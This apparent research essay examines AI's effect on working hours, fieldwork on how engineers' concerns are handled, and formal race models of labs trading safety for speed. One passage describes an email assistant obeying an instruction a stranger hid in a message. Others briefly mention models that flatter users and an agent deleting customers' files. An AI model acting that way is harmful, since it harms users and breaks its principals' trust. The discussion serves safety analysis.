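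The hours are the span of a workday, including any breaks, so someone who goes to the gym at lunchtime and finishes an hour later has a longer span but hasn't worked more. AI may well encourage such breaks. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* reports research by the video-conferencing company Zoom in which workers said that AI saved them 30 minutes a day, and some used the time for exercise or errands.

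The comparison can't show that AI lengthened anyone's day, because people with long days and a lot to do have more reason to try it. Non-users are now also an unusual group, since ActivTrak found that 80% of employees already use AI. Some non-users may have jobs that involve less time at a computer, which would shorten their recorded days whatever tools they used.

ActivTrak also compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI, a better design because it compares people with themselves. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that time spent on email rose by 104% and on messaging by 145%, while the average period of uninterrupted work became 9% shorter. Time spent on every kind of activity rose by at least 27%.

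That last result is hard to explain by longer days alone. If every part of an eight-hour day grew by 27%, the day would last more than ten hours. In the company's later comparison, even heavy users averaged shorter days than that. Something else must explain part of the increase, such as changes in people's jobs or in what the software recorded.

ActivTrak's results also vary a lot between reports. In 2025 it found that AI users' workdays were eight minutes longer than non-users'. In October 2026 it reported a difference of up to 90 minutes, in *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). AI use may have changed greatly between the reports, but the samples and definitions may have changed too.

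None of this work was specifically about frontier labs. ActivTrak has a commercial interest in the results because it sells tools for measuring how AI affects productivity, and a manager who reads that AI is lengthening the workday unnoticed has a reason to buy them. Zoom has the opposite interest because it sells AI features that are supposed to save time.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

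Anthropic published a study of its own technical staff in December 2025. According to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, the company surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 people at length and examined records of how employees used Claude Code. Of these studies, this one comes closest to covering the people who build frontier models.

The summary *Anthropic Study* (2025) reports that employees estimated they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work, and otherwise worked back and forth with Claude and checked the results. Claude Code took about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier.

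Without Claude, the engineers would not have done 27% of the work they used it for, including documentation and exploratory projects that had once seemed not worth the effort. If they used Claude for 59% of all their work, then about 16% of everything they did was extra, so some of the time they saved went into new tasks. This could make their work more careful, for example if they wrote tests they would previously have skipped, but it doesn't shorten their working day.

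Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* can't show how much AI raised productivity. It asked people to remember how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, and few of them are likely to have kept a record. Its first question asked for their name, so engineers might have hesitated to tell their employer that its main product slows them down. Anthropic also benefits from a large estimate because it sells that product.

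Its 2026 successor, by Wilmers and colleagues, relied more on activity records, which do not depend on memory. But agents can split a task into many small changes, so the rise in code submissions may overstate the gain in useful work. The increase in meetings is easier to interpret, since it suggests that people used some of the effort they saved on coding to coordinate with one another.

### METR's experiments

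Surveys and activity records don't establish whether AI makes the same person faster at the same task. METR, a nonprofit research institute, tested this by randomly deciding when developers could use AI. According to Willison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a former OpenAI researcher founded METR, which has contributed to safety documents for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR doesn't sell coding tools, so it has less direct interest in the result than Anthropic does.

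In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source software projects that they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet believed that it was speeding them up. This is a good reason to be sceptical of the 50% gain that Anthropic's engineers reported later that year. However, the tools used in the trial are now badly out of date.

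METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some who did take part withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most (METR, 2026).

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI would cut the first to one hour but leave the second at four. The trial can detect a large saving if the developer enters both tasks, but it will measure no saving if the developer keeps the first one back to be sure of using AI on it.

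Working with several agents at once also makes the time spent on each task misleading. Suppose a developer starts agents on three tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and finishes all three after three hours. Each task appears to have taken an hour longer than it would have by hand, even though the developer has done six hours' work in three.

In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) nevertheless concluded that newer models were speeding developers up by a meaningful amount, probably more than the raw data showed. TFD (2026), a blogger, reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall, rising to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This analysis has the same selection problem. Some people have quoted an 18% gain from the trial, but Bowley (2026) points out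 in *METR’s developer productivity research* that METR didn't present this as a finding.

Random assignment makes METR's design the best of these for showing cause and effect, but the participants in its first trial were open-source developers rather than staff at frontier labs. The trial also measured the time taken to finish a task, which does not determine the length of the working day because developers who finish sooner can either stop work or start something else.

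### The four-day week

Several technology companies have predicted that AI will shorten the working week. Google suggested some years ago that AI could make a four-day week possible, according to TechSpot, well before OpenAI recommended one to other employers. Burleigh quotes Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, who told the New York Times in 2025 that "every company will support three days, four days a week."

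AI tools can shorten working hours only if they save time and employers or workers then use that time for rest. The evidence that AI saves time is fairly good. If Anthropic's engineers became 50% more productive, they could have done their old week's work in less than three and a half days. Gallup's surveys also suggest that AI saves time on some tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, although most notice no change in mental effort.

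There is much less evidence that people get the time back. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans with full-time computer jobs. The time-tracking company Hubstaff paid for the poll. Among those who used AI, 46% said their employer now expected them to handle more. Only 26% said they put the time they saved into extra work, so some people seem to keep part of it for themselves. Managers may keep more. In *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, Cawley (2026) reports that bosses say AI has shortened their day, but most ordinary workers disagree.

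Employers may also raise their demands before the tools have saved any time. An Amazon software developer told the Guardian that the tools didn't make the team much faster, but that managers kept saying they would and that speed was the top priority. Amazon replied that the newspaper had drawn broad conclusions from a few interviews and that the company's employees were spending less time on routine work. Both comments appear in Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload*.

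These results suggest that a shorter week won't follow automatically from better tools, though they don't refute the prediction, which has no firm date and is mostly about ordinary companies. Frontier labs seem especially unlikely to adopt a shorter week soon. Their researchers already have more ideas than they can test, so an hour saved on one experiment can go into preparing the next. Rivals have the same tools, so a lab that used its productivity gains to give staff more time off would expect to fall behind. Limited computing power may eventually restrict how much extra work is worth doing, but engineers waiting for chips can still check more of the agents' code.

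The munitions workers' long weeks ended for reasons that had little to do with efficient management. Pencavel notes that the economist John Hicks thought most employers had probably never considered that they could cut hours without losing output. Most western European countries passed laws for some form of eight-hour day by autumn 1919, while Britain, Italy and the United States moved to a 48-hour week through collective agreements.

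California law doesn't limit how many hours a week engineers at the labs can work, so a shorter week would probably depend on their bargaining power. The researchers Meta tried to recruit in 2025 could probably have demanded a three-day week, but the offers reported in the press were about money.

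## Academic fieldwork on how engineers' tasks and concerns are managed

A researcher who spends months in an office can see what engineers do during long hours and why they stay, which time records don't show. The researcher can follow a task from a manager's request to the late night it leads to. The most detailed studies of this kind describe software engineers in the 1980s and 1990s. More recently, researchers have interviewed many people who build AI about what they do when a task worries them, but these interviews seem to have rarely included people at frontier labs.

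### How a working day fills up

For *The Time Famine*, Perlow (1999) spent nine months studying the software group of a large American corporation she called Ditto. The group had those nine months to develop a colour laser printer, although Ditto usually took three years or more to develop a product. One manager said the whole division would fold if they failed. Perlow was in the office about four days a week and followed each of the group's 17 members for at least half a day. On chosen days, the twelve engineers also kept logs and wore watches that beeped every hour to remind them.

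The engineers spent nearly 60% of their time working alone but complained that they couldn't concentrate. The 35 logs help explain this, since three-quarters of the engineers' uninterrupted stretches lasted an hour or less. One Wednesday, an engineer called Andy was at work for more than 12 hours, and his only stretch of solitary work longer than 25 minutes began at 4:50 p.m. Until then, colleagues kept stopping by about a faulty network card, some test patterns and the release plan. The engineers judged 96% of such interactions helpful to somebody but only 10% urgent.

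Perlow attributes the long hours to a cycle. Under deadline pressure, managers treat the latest problem as a crisis and want it solved at once. An engineer drops the planned task and interrupts whoever can help, so that person's work stops too. The postponed tasks fall behind until they also become crises. Engineers then come in early or stay late to find quiet, but so many do this that they interrupt one another then too.

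One engineer expected to finish her main task by noon, but then a senior manager asked for a demonstration. She worked through the weekend and still didn't finish. Another spent four months asking managers for a $5,000 telephone help line for a program she didn't know. They agreed only when her work was very late, and by then she had solved most of the problems herself.

Ditto's pay system kept the cycle going by rewarding people for solving crises. Perlow saw the confidential rankings that managers used to set raises, and the comments on all ten of the top engineers mentioned long hours. The top two worked 80 to 100 hours a week, while one of the lowest-ranked had a "light work load". The company also discouraged the help that might have prevented crises. When the only engineer with experience of the new technology asked how to balance his own work with helping colleagues, his manager told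 him to help them on his own time.

Engineers' hours were also partly for show. One engineer started work at 2 a.m. once a week. She used to do this at her kitchen table, but switched to the office after her manager saw her there and was impressed.

Some of this probably applies to AI labs. The former OpenAI employee who went in at weekends to catch up may have wanted the same quiet as Ditto's engineers. Engineers can probably keep an AI agent waiting for an answer more easily than a colleague, unless managers start to see idle agents as a sign that an engineer isn't working.

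### An experiment with quiet time

Perlow then persuaded the group to change its timetable. In the first phase, engineers avoided interrupting one another before noon on three days a week, and 10 of the 17 members rated their productivity above average. In the second, they confined their interactions to the hours between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. every day, and 7 members rated their productivity above average. When they returned to the first timetable, 11 did. Engineers said they had begun to save up their questions, and managers checked on them less often.

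The group launched the printer on time, which had happened only once before in the division's history, and the division's vice president credited quiet time. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because people rated their own productivity, a difference of four people is small, and the study had no comparison group.

Quiet time had also mostly disappeared six months after the launch. Managers tried to revive it when the next product fell behind, but engineers ignored it because Ditto still rewarded them for finishing their own urgent work, regardless of the effect on everyone else's. A lab that banned Sunday messages would probably have the same trouble if its performance reviews still favoured people who answered them. Two years after the launch, however, Perlow still saw managers checking on work less often than they used to.

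### Control through belief

At Ditto, managers asked for work at short notice and ranked people by their hours. *Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 1992) describes a company where managers seldom needed to do this. Kunda studied the engineering division of a large technology firm, which he called Tech, through its everyday rituals, interviews with its members and the many texts it produced about itself. According to the book, the company's official story was that its culture drove employees to the highest levels of performance and personal fulfilment.

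Kunda called Tech's method normative control. Managers repeatedly state the company's values in speeches, workshops and newsletters. They keep job descriptions loose and tell engineers to decide what needs doing. Since no fixed amount of work counts as enough, engineers judge themselves by their commitment, and they see colleagues win respect by doing more than anyone asked. Engineers who can't keep up are then likely to blame themselves rather than an unreasonable workload.

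Engineers at Tech had real freedom, but the company rewarded only one way of using it. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, describes how Tech used rewards and sanctions to enforce a form of autonomy that got the most out of people "while breaking their lives in the process." At Anthropic, Vendrov concluded that he should work harder because he couldn't win the arguments, which closely fits this pattern. The theory is hard to test, though, because engineers who have learned to love the work behave the same way as those who simply love it.

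A lab's mission may control its staff even more strongly than Tech's culture did, but it also gives them a standard for judging their leaders. An engineer who joined a lab to make AI safe can accuse the lab of breaking its promise, as some have done in public protests. That accusation is harder to make against a company that promised only to sell good computers.

### What happens to a concern

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about times when a system they had to work on raised ethical concerns. In mid-2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. Only 35 respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 staff. Military uses were the most common worry, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. The researchers recruited volunteers through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, so the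 results can't show how common such concerns are. The study is more useful for showing what happens after an engineer has a concern.

Whether engineers could raise a concern and have it addressed depended largely on how far it conflicted with the employer's plans. One engineer noticed a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. Recent accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry mistake. The same engineer objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates, because it could wrongly deny people insurance, and suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client didn't care, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him. Objections to the business itself were almost impossible to raise. An engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending, but thought that saying so would be like asking the founders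 to close the company.

Engineers sometimes had more success with business arguments than moral ones. A machine-learning researcher feared that software for identifying people from their faces would help surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by pointing out that the team was short of staff. The company's records might mention the staff shortage but not his ethical concern.

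Refusing outright sometimes worked too. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients and told a manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. Others did the work badly on purpose, moved to another project or resigned. One man turned down a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly. Another engineer, the only capable developer on a project, thought that resigning had probably ended it. Engineers with scarce skills therefore had power mainly when the company had no replacement available. A frontier lab can eventually replace most of its engineers, but perhaps not in the last weeks before a launch.

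Savings, supportive parents and a lack of dependants made it easier to object, while family expenses and work visas made it harder. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking, but some respondents also found it hard to confront a friendly boss. Several lab employees have praised their easy access to pleasant executives, but that friendliness may also make it harder to raise concerns.

In a larger survey, 74% of 421 developers told researchers in Oslo that they would, if asked, build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on for their current employer. The 74% figure is hard to interpret because the wording could cover anything from mass surveillance to an ordinary security control, and people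 don't always do what they predict.

### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

Some employees have the job of raising concerns. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies. Product teams usually said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff often failed to change the products because they had little authority and depended on persuasion.

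Launch dates were one obstacle. Leaders set them partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how to use the time and staff available before launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the release. The same suggestion would have been much easier to act on at the design stage. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, remembered pressure to "get this thing out" but no hostility.

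Companies judged teams by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, so people had less reason to look for or address harms that didn't lower those figures. James, an intern at a company that depended on users' engagement, had to look for proof that leaving the product unchanged would lose more money than slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find it. When ethics staff suggested testing whether a model worked equally well for different groups, engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. At a frontier lab, an engineer whose target is better coding will quickly notice a model that fails programming tests, but may pay less attention to one that flatters its users.

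Checklists can narrow people's attention further. *Power and Play*, by Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, discusses earlier evidence that ethics toolkits limit criticism to the problems they list and make broader objections seem illegitimate. Widder (2024) warns in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that the field's preference for numbers can similarly push aside what people know from having experienced harm.

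Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Sudden transfers such as Meta's "drafting" could have the same effect, since a newcomer may not know which faults a team has discussed or whom to tell about a new one.

Speaking up could also damage a career. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch, and he had no protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure.

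Some managers seemed not to see a problem. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical issues rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

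*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that AI startup founders felt torn between their own belief in careful, sceptical science and a business culture that rewards speed and optimistic promises.

### Who is responsible for the whole

Suppose a lab is building an assistant that reads email. One engineer trains it to follow instructions more reliably, another connects it to the inbox, and a tester checks whether it will help someone make a weapon. Even if all three do their jobs well, the assistant may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message, because the fault comes from combining instruction-following with inbox access, and nobody was assigned to test the two together. OpenAI has staff who work on this particular fault, but a lab can't assign anyone to prevent a new one until somebody has thought of it.

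Engineers seem to see themselves as responsible only for their own tasks. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Dawn Nafus in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, which can lead them to ignore harm elsewhere. The same may happen within a single company. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several teams or levels of management share responsibility, it can become impossible to identify anyone answerable for a bad outcome.

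An engineer with a doubt can pass it to someone more senior, usually a product manager. The engineers in Widder's study and the ethics staff in Ali's both saw product managers as the decision-makers. But *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025), which asked product managers about generative AI, found that they saw themselves as upholding rules set by their leaders. The study combined 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people. Product managers could review their own team's work or protect private data without special support, but they needed backing from above for audits and delayed launches. If an engineer assumes that the product manager will stop a bad release, and the product manager is waiting for leaders to act, the doubt may never reach anyone willing to stop the release.

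Where leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely. This is the largest effect in the study, and it may refer to odds, which the researchers' statistical method normally compares. If 20% of teams without support followed a practice, fourteen times the odds would mean that about 78% of teams with support did. Careful companies may attract both committed leaders and conscientious product managers, so the support may not have caused the whole difference. The sample included people who only used AI tools at work as well as people who put AI into products.

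Staff can also pass responsibility to other companies. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has reported on San Francisco's AI circles, told 80,000 Hours that many people in the industry believe somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. Executives use the same argument to justify racing to build it. If staff at every lab accept the argument, nobody feels responsible for the race.

### The case for dividing the work

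Every complicated industry divides its labour, and no engineer can understand a whole frontier model. Someone who writes networking code is poorly placed to judge whether the model could help a terrorist grow a virus, and a specialist with the right training and enough time will usually judge it better. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) therefore advises engineers to concentrate on ethical questions within their own domain, where they have some influence.

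Separating responsibilities can also protect people's judgment. *What's my role* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, describes a proposal to assign conflicting responsibilities to different bodies and add independent oversight. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch shouldn't also decide whether the model has passed its safety tests, even if the manager is honest.

Some evidence suggests that specialisation has improved ethics work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, testing a system for unfair treatment often depended on one enthusiast, a public scandal or an informal conversation. Since 2023, more studies have described regular procedures and dedicated jobs, and at some companies good documentation counts towards performance reviews. Different studies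 interviewed different people, which could explain part of the change, but one researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 also found that they saw ethics being taken more seriously. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but aren't fully independent of it.

The frontier labs may have gone further than the companies Ali and colleagues studied in 2022. Their testers have written safety policies to apply, and dangerous abilities are a central concern rather than something added to another team's product. Anthropic promises that staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously, that it will protect them from retaliation, and that complaints about the officer in charge can go to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these commitments at 90% for encouraging people to speak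 up. The score is based on the company's written commitments, and an engineer deciding whether to report a breach would also want to know how the company has treated people who reported one.

The argument for specialists is persuasive if they have the authority to delay a release and enough time to find problems that would justify a delay, but many of Ali's interviewees had neither. Deng and colleagues found that teams still disagreed about who was responsible for documentation, struggled to keep it current while models changed quickly, and sometimes feared that it had become a paperwork exercise. Specialists also depend on other engineers to report odd behaviour, because they can't investigate a strange result that someone on another team saw but decided was not their problem.

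### Few outsiders get in

Most of the recent research relies on interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it. Interviews are good for learning what worries people, but they depend on what people remember and choose to say. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of language-model development, notes that little is known about how teams interpret a model's behaviour from day to day or argue over how to evaluate it.

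Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four participants wouldn't allow a recording. The researchers didn't name the companies, but all had about 6,000 employees or more. That rules out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were far smaller in 2022, but not Google or Meta.

People who want to understand the frontier labs often study what surrounds them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues observed the wider AI safety community through its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They described a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and may be prone to thinking alike. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson studied hiring pages because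 the companies guard their strategies. Sun's reporting, which she calls an "anthropology of disruption" according to Qureshi (2026), may be the closest thing to fieldwork among these engineers, but she talks to people in the city rather than observing them at work.

Anthropic's researchers have published activity records from inside their own company, but outsiders can't check how well these describe the work. Perlow could compare what Ditto's engineers did with what their managers wrote about them in private. Without similar access to a frontier lab, outsiders can't tell whether managers rate an engineer who delays a launch over a failed test above or below a colleague who worked all weekend to meet the launch date.

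## Models of why companies and individuals race

Researchers have built formal models of why companies might cut back on safety in a race and why individuals might work longer than they want. These models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit OpenAI or Anthropic. They are still useful for checking the common claim that competition between labs forces their engineers to overwork.

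### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

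A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Its payoff, the chance that its own AI works, would then be just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back only if *s* − *d* is at most *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. So the leader can choose safety up to *d*/*e* without being overtaken, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong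 and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 at that enmity, the follower could overtake with safety just under 0.6, which it would prefer to the expected payoff of 0.48 from letting the leader win. Both teams would be better off if the leader won at 0.8 than at 0.5, but the follower cannot commit to holding back.

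### More rivals and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, a team can make up for most differences in skill by skimping on safety. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
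| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than skimping on safety in deciding who wins. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

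Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, because nobody can tell that they are behind or that a rival is close. Once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on enmity and µ. The labs are probably closest to the last column, since they can test one another's products and often hire one another's staff. More secrecy might not help them because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, it can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

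The paper recommends merging teams and reducing enmity, for example by sharing technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study another remedy, in which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI, so that losing would matter less. Engineers who have changed labs and kept shares in their old employer are already in a similar position on a small scale, since they would still gain if that company won.

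Two of the model's assumptions fit the labs badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, but labs release many models and can earn billions from second place. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race with many rounds, in which unsafe companies move faster but bear the risk themselves. Labs face both kinds of risk. A company whose agent deletes customers' files suffers much of the harm itself, but if its model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on other people.

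The executives usually say they race because they expect a rival to be careless, which is also different from enmity. Teams in the model, by contrast, correctly anticipate how careful the winner will be. A lab with no enmity that expected a rival to win with safety of 0.2 would rather win itself with safety of 0.3. If the rival had the same low opinion of the lab, both would cut safety because each had misjudged the other.

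### Working long hours to stand out

George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) gave the standard explanation of why individuals might work too much. Employers can't see directly which workers are best, so they judge by visible signs such as pace or hours. Good workers push themselves harder than they would like so that employers don't mistake them for weaker ones.

Suppose an eager engineer is happy to work 55 hours a week and would pay $2,000 a year to avoid each weekly hour beyond that. A reluctant colleague is happy to work 45 hours and would pay $3,000 a year to avoid each further one. Both value a promotion at $60,000 a year. The company wants to promote the eager engineer but can only tell the two apart by the hours they work. The reluctant engineer would work up to 65 hours to get the promotion, so the eager one has to work just over 65 to stand out. The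 company promotes the engineer it wanted, but that engineer works about ten hours a week more than he or she would like.

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) looked for this pattern among associates, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners, at two large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each gains from having hard-working colleagues. The firms can't directly observe how willing an associate is to work hard, so they rely heavily on billable hours when deciding whom to promote. The study found evidence that this leads associates to work inefficiently long hours.

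Later surveys suggest that many law firm associates would give up money for time. In ABA Journal's *The Ultimate Time-Money Trade-off*, 84.2% of 2,377 associates said they would accept lower pay for a lower billable-hour requirement. The survey was unscientific, and nearly three-quarters of respondents had practised for five years or less. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that more than half of the "Gen-Z" associates in another survey would also trade some salary for fewer billable hours. These answers fit the rat-race model, because an associate who asks for shorter hours alone may look uncommitted. But they would also fit a simpler explanation, that many young lawyers dislike their jobs and don't lose any pay by telling a survey they would accept less.

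Bloomberg Law reports that billable hours alone were not associated with significantly higher pay for law firm partners. Their pay depended more on bringing in work and charging clients higher rates. Hours may therefore matter most while a firm is deciding whom to promote.

### Long hours as an audition

*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) offers a rival explanation. In its model, neither new associates nor their firm know whether the associates have the talent to be partners, and both learn more as the associates do more tasks. Long hours therefore help reveal who has that talent, and associates who learn that they won't become partners have no reason to keep working them. Consistent with this, lawyers with about ten years' experience who left private law firms or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly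 pay often rose.

If everyone's hours were limited, the firm would lose a test of talent under the audition model, but mainly a test of eagerness under the rat-race model. A test of talent may be worth some long weeks. Both models predict that young professionals work longer than they want, so evidence that they do can't be used to choose between the two.

Like law firms, labs pay new staff well and offer a large later reward, which at labs comes through shares. High starting pay doesn't rule out a rat race, since Rebitzer and Taylor found that the law firms with the richest partners also paid new associates more than smaller firms did. But labs don't generally dismiss everyone they fail to promote, and in a company of thousands, one person's effort hardly affects the value of anyone else's shares. Managers who want reliable people for the next launch probably have a stronger reason to reward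 long hours than colleagues who hold shares do.

Hours are also easy to count. *The Rat Race as an Information Forcing Device* examines why organisations promote people on billable hours when good judgment under pressure may better predict success. It argues that a contest over something measurable can reveal qualities that are harder to see. A sprint before a launch might show a manager which engineers stay calm when a system fails, but it is less likely to show which of them would have noticed a dangerous flaw with another week to look for it.

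### How one race feeds the other

Competition between companies can make the contest between engineers harsher by raising the value of winning it. If a race with rivals made the promotion in the earlier example worth $90,000 instead of $60,000, perhaps because it came with shares in a fast-growing company, the reluctant engineer would work up to 75 hours to get it. The eager one would then have to work more than 75 to win, even though nobody had ordered either of them to work those hours.

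The company might gain very little from the extra hours. In the munitions factory Pencavel studied, working more than 60 hours a week hardly increased output. A rat race can continue even after the extra hours stop being productive, because they still show commitment.

If the extra hours do increase capability, their effect on safety depends on which lab's staff work them. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 0.5. If overtime at the leading lab adds 0.1 to its capability, its safety level can rise to 0.75. If the follower's staff add 0.1 instead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25. If both add 0.1, the lead and the leader's safety level stay the same, but staff at both labs are more tired. Tired staff may also make mistakes that leave the model less safe than the company intended.

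These numbers partly support the executives' argument, since a larger lead allows more caution. But if a follower closes half the gap, even its own payoff falls, from 0.3 to 0.15, because it still loses and the winner's AI is more dangerous. Real companies have more reason to catch up than those in the model, because a better second-place product still brings in customers.

### When the overtime goes into safety

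Long hours don't have to make a race more dangerous, because safety staff work them too. A team that spends a weekend testing a model before a fixed launch date may find a fault without delaying the launch. In the race model, Batson's efforts at Anthropic to understand AI models faster than they change would add safety without reducing speed.

But companies may use such gains to go faster. Suppose overtime by safety researchers gives both labs in the same example an extra 0.1 of safety without slowing them down. At first the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But the follower can now overtake with safety of almost 0.4 instead of 0.3, and it would prefer this to the 0.36 it could expect if the leader won. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut other precautions until its safety is back to 0.5, which leaves the chance of disaster the same as before the overtime.

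This result holds only if the company can trade one precaution for another. A rule forbidding release until a model passes certain tests could preserve the gain, if the company followed it even when a rival was close.

Some safety work also takes time that overtime can't replace. Suppose everyone at a lab, including the safety staff, works 50% longer, and each new generation of models arrives after eight months instead of twelve. Safety researchers would work as many hours on each generation as before but have four fewer months to watch how people used it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about AI systems that help with safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers can use each generation for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so they can expect to have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.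 The argument would be weaker if racing also led companies to devote much more computing power and staff to safety.

### When companies can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI model exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances.

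If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing development is an equilibrium and racing is not, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down even if the other raced. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Anthropic reportedly will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. That policy makes sense in this middle range, where a credible agreement could lead companies to slow down without changing their preferences.

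Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so safety researchers' weekend work may help. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development, so the companies would still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

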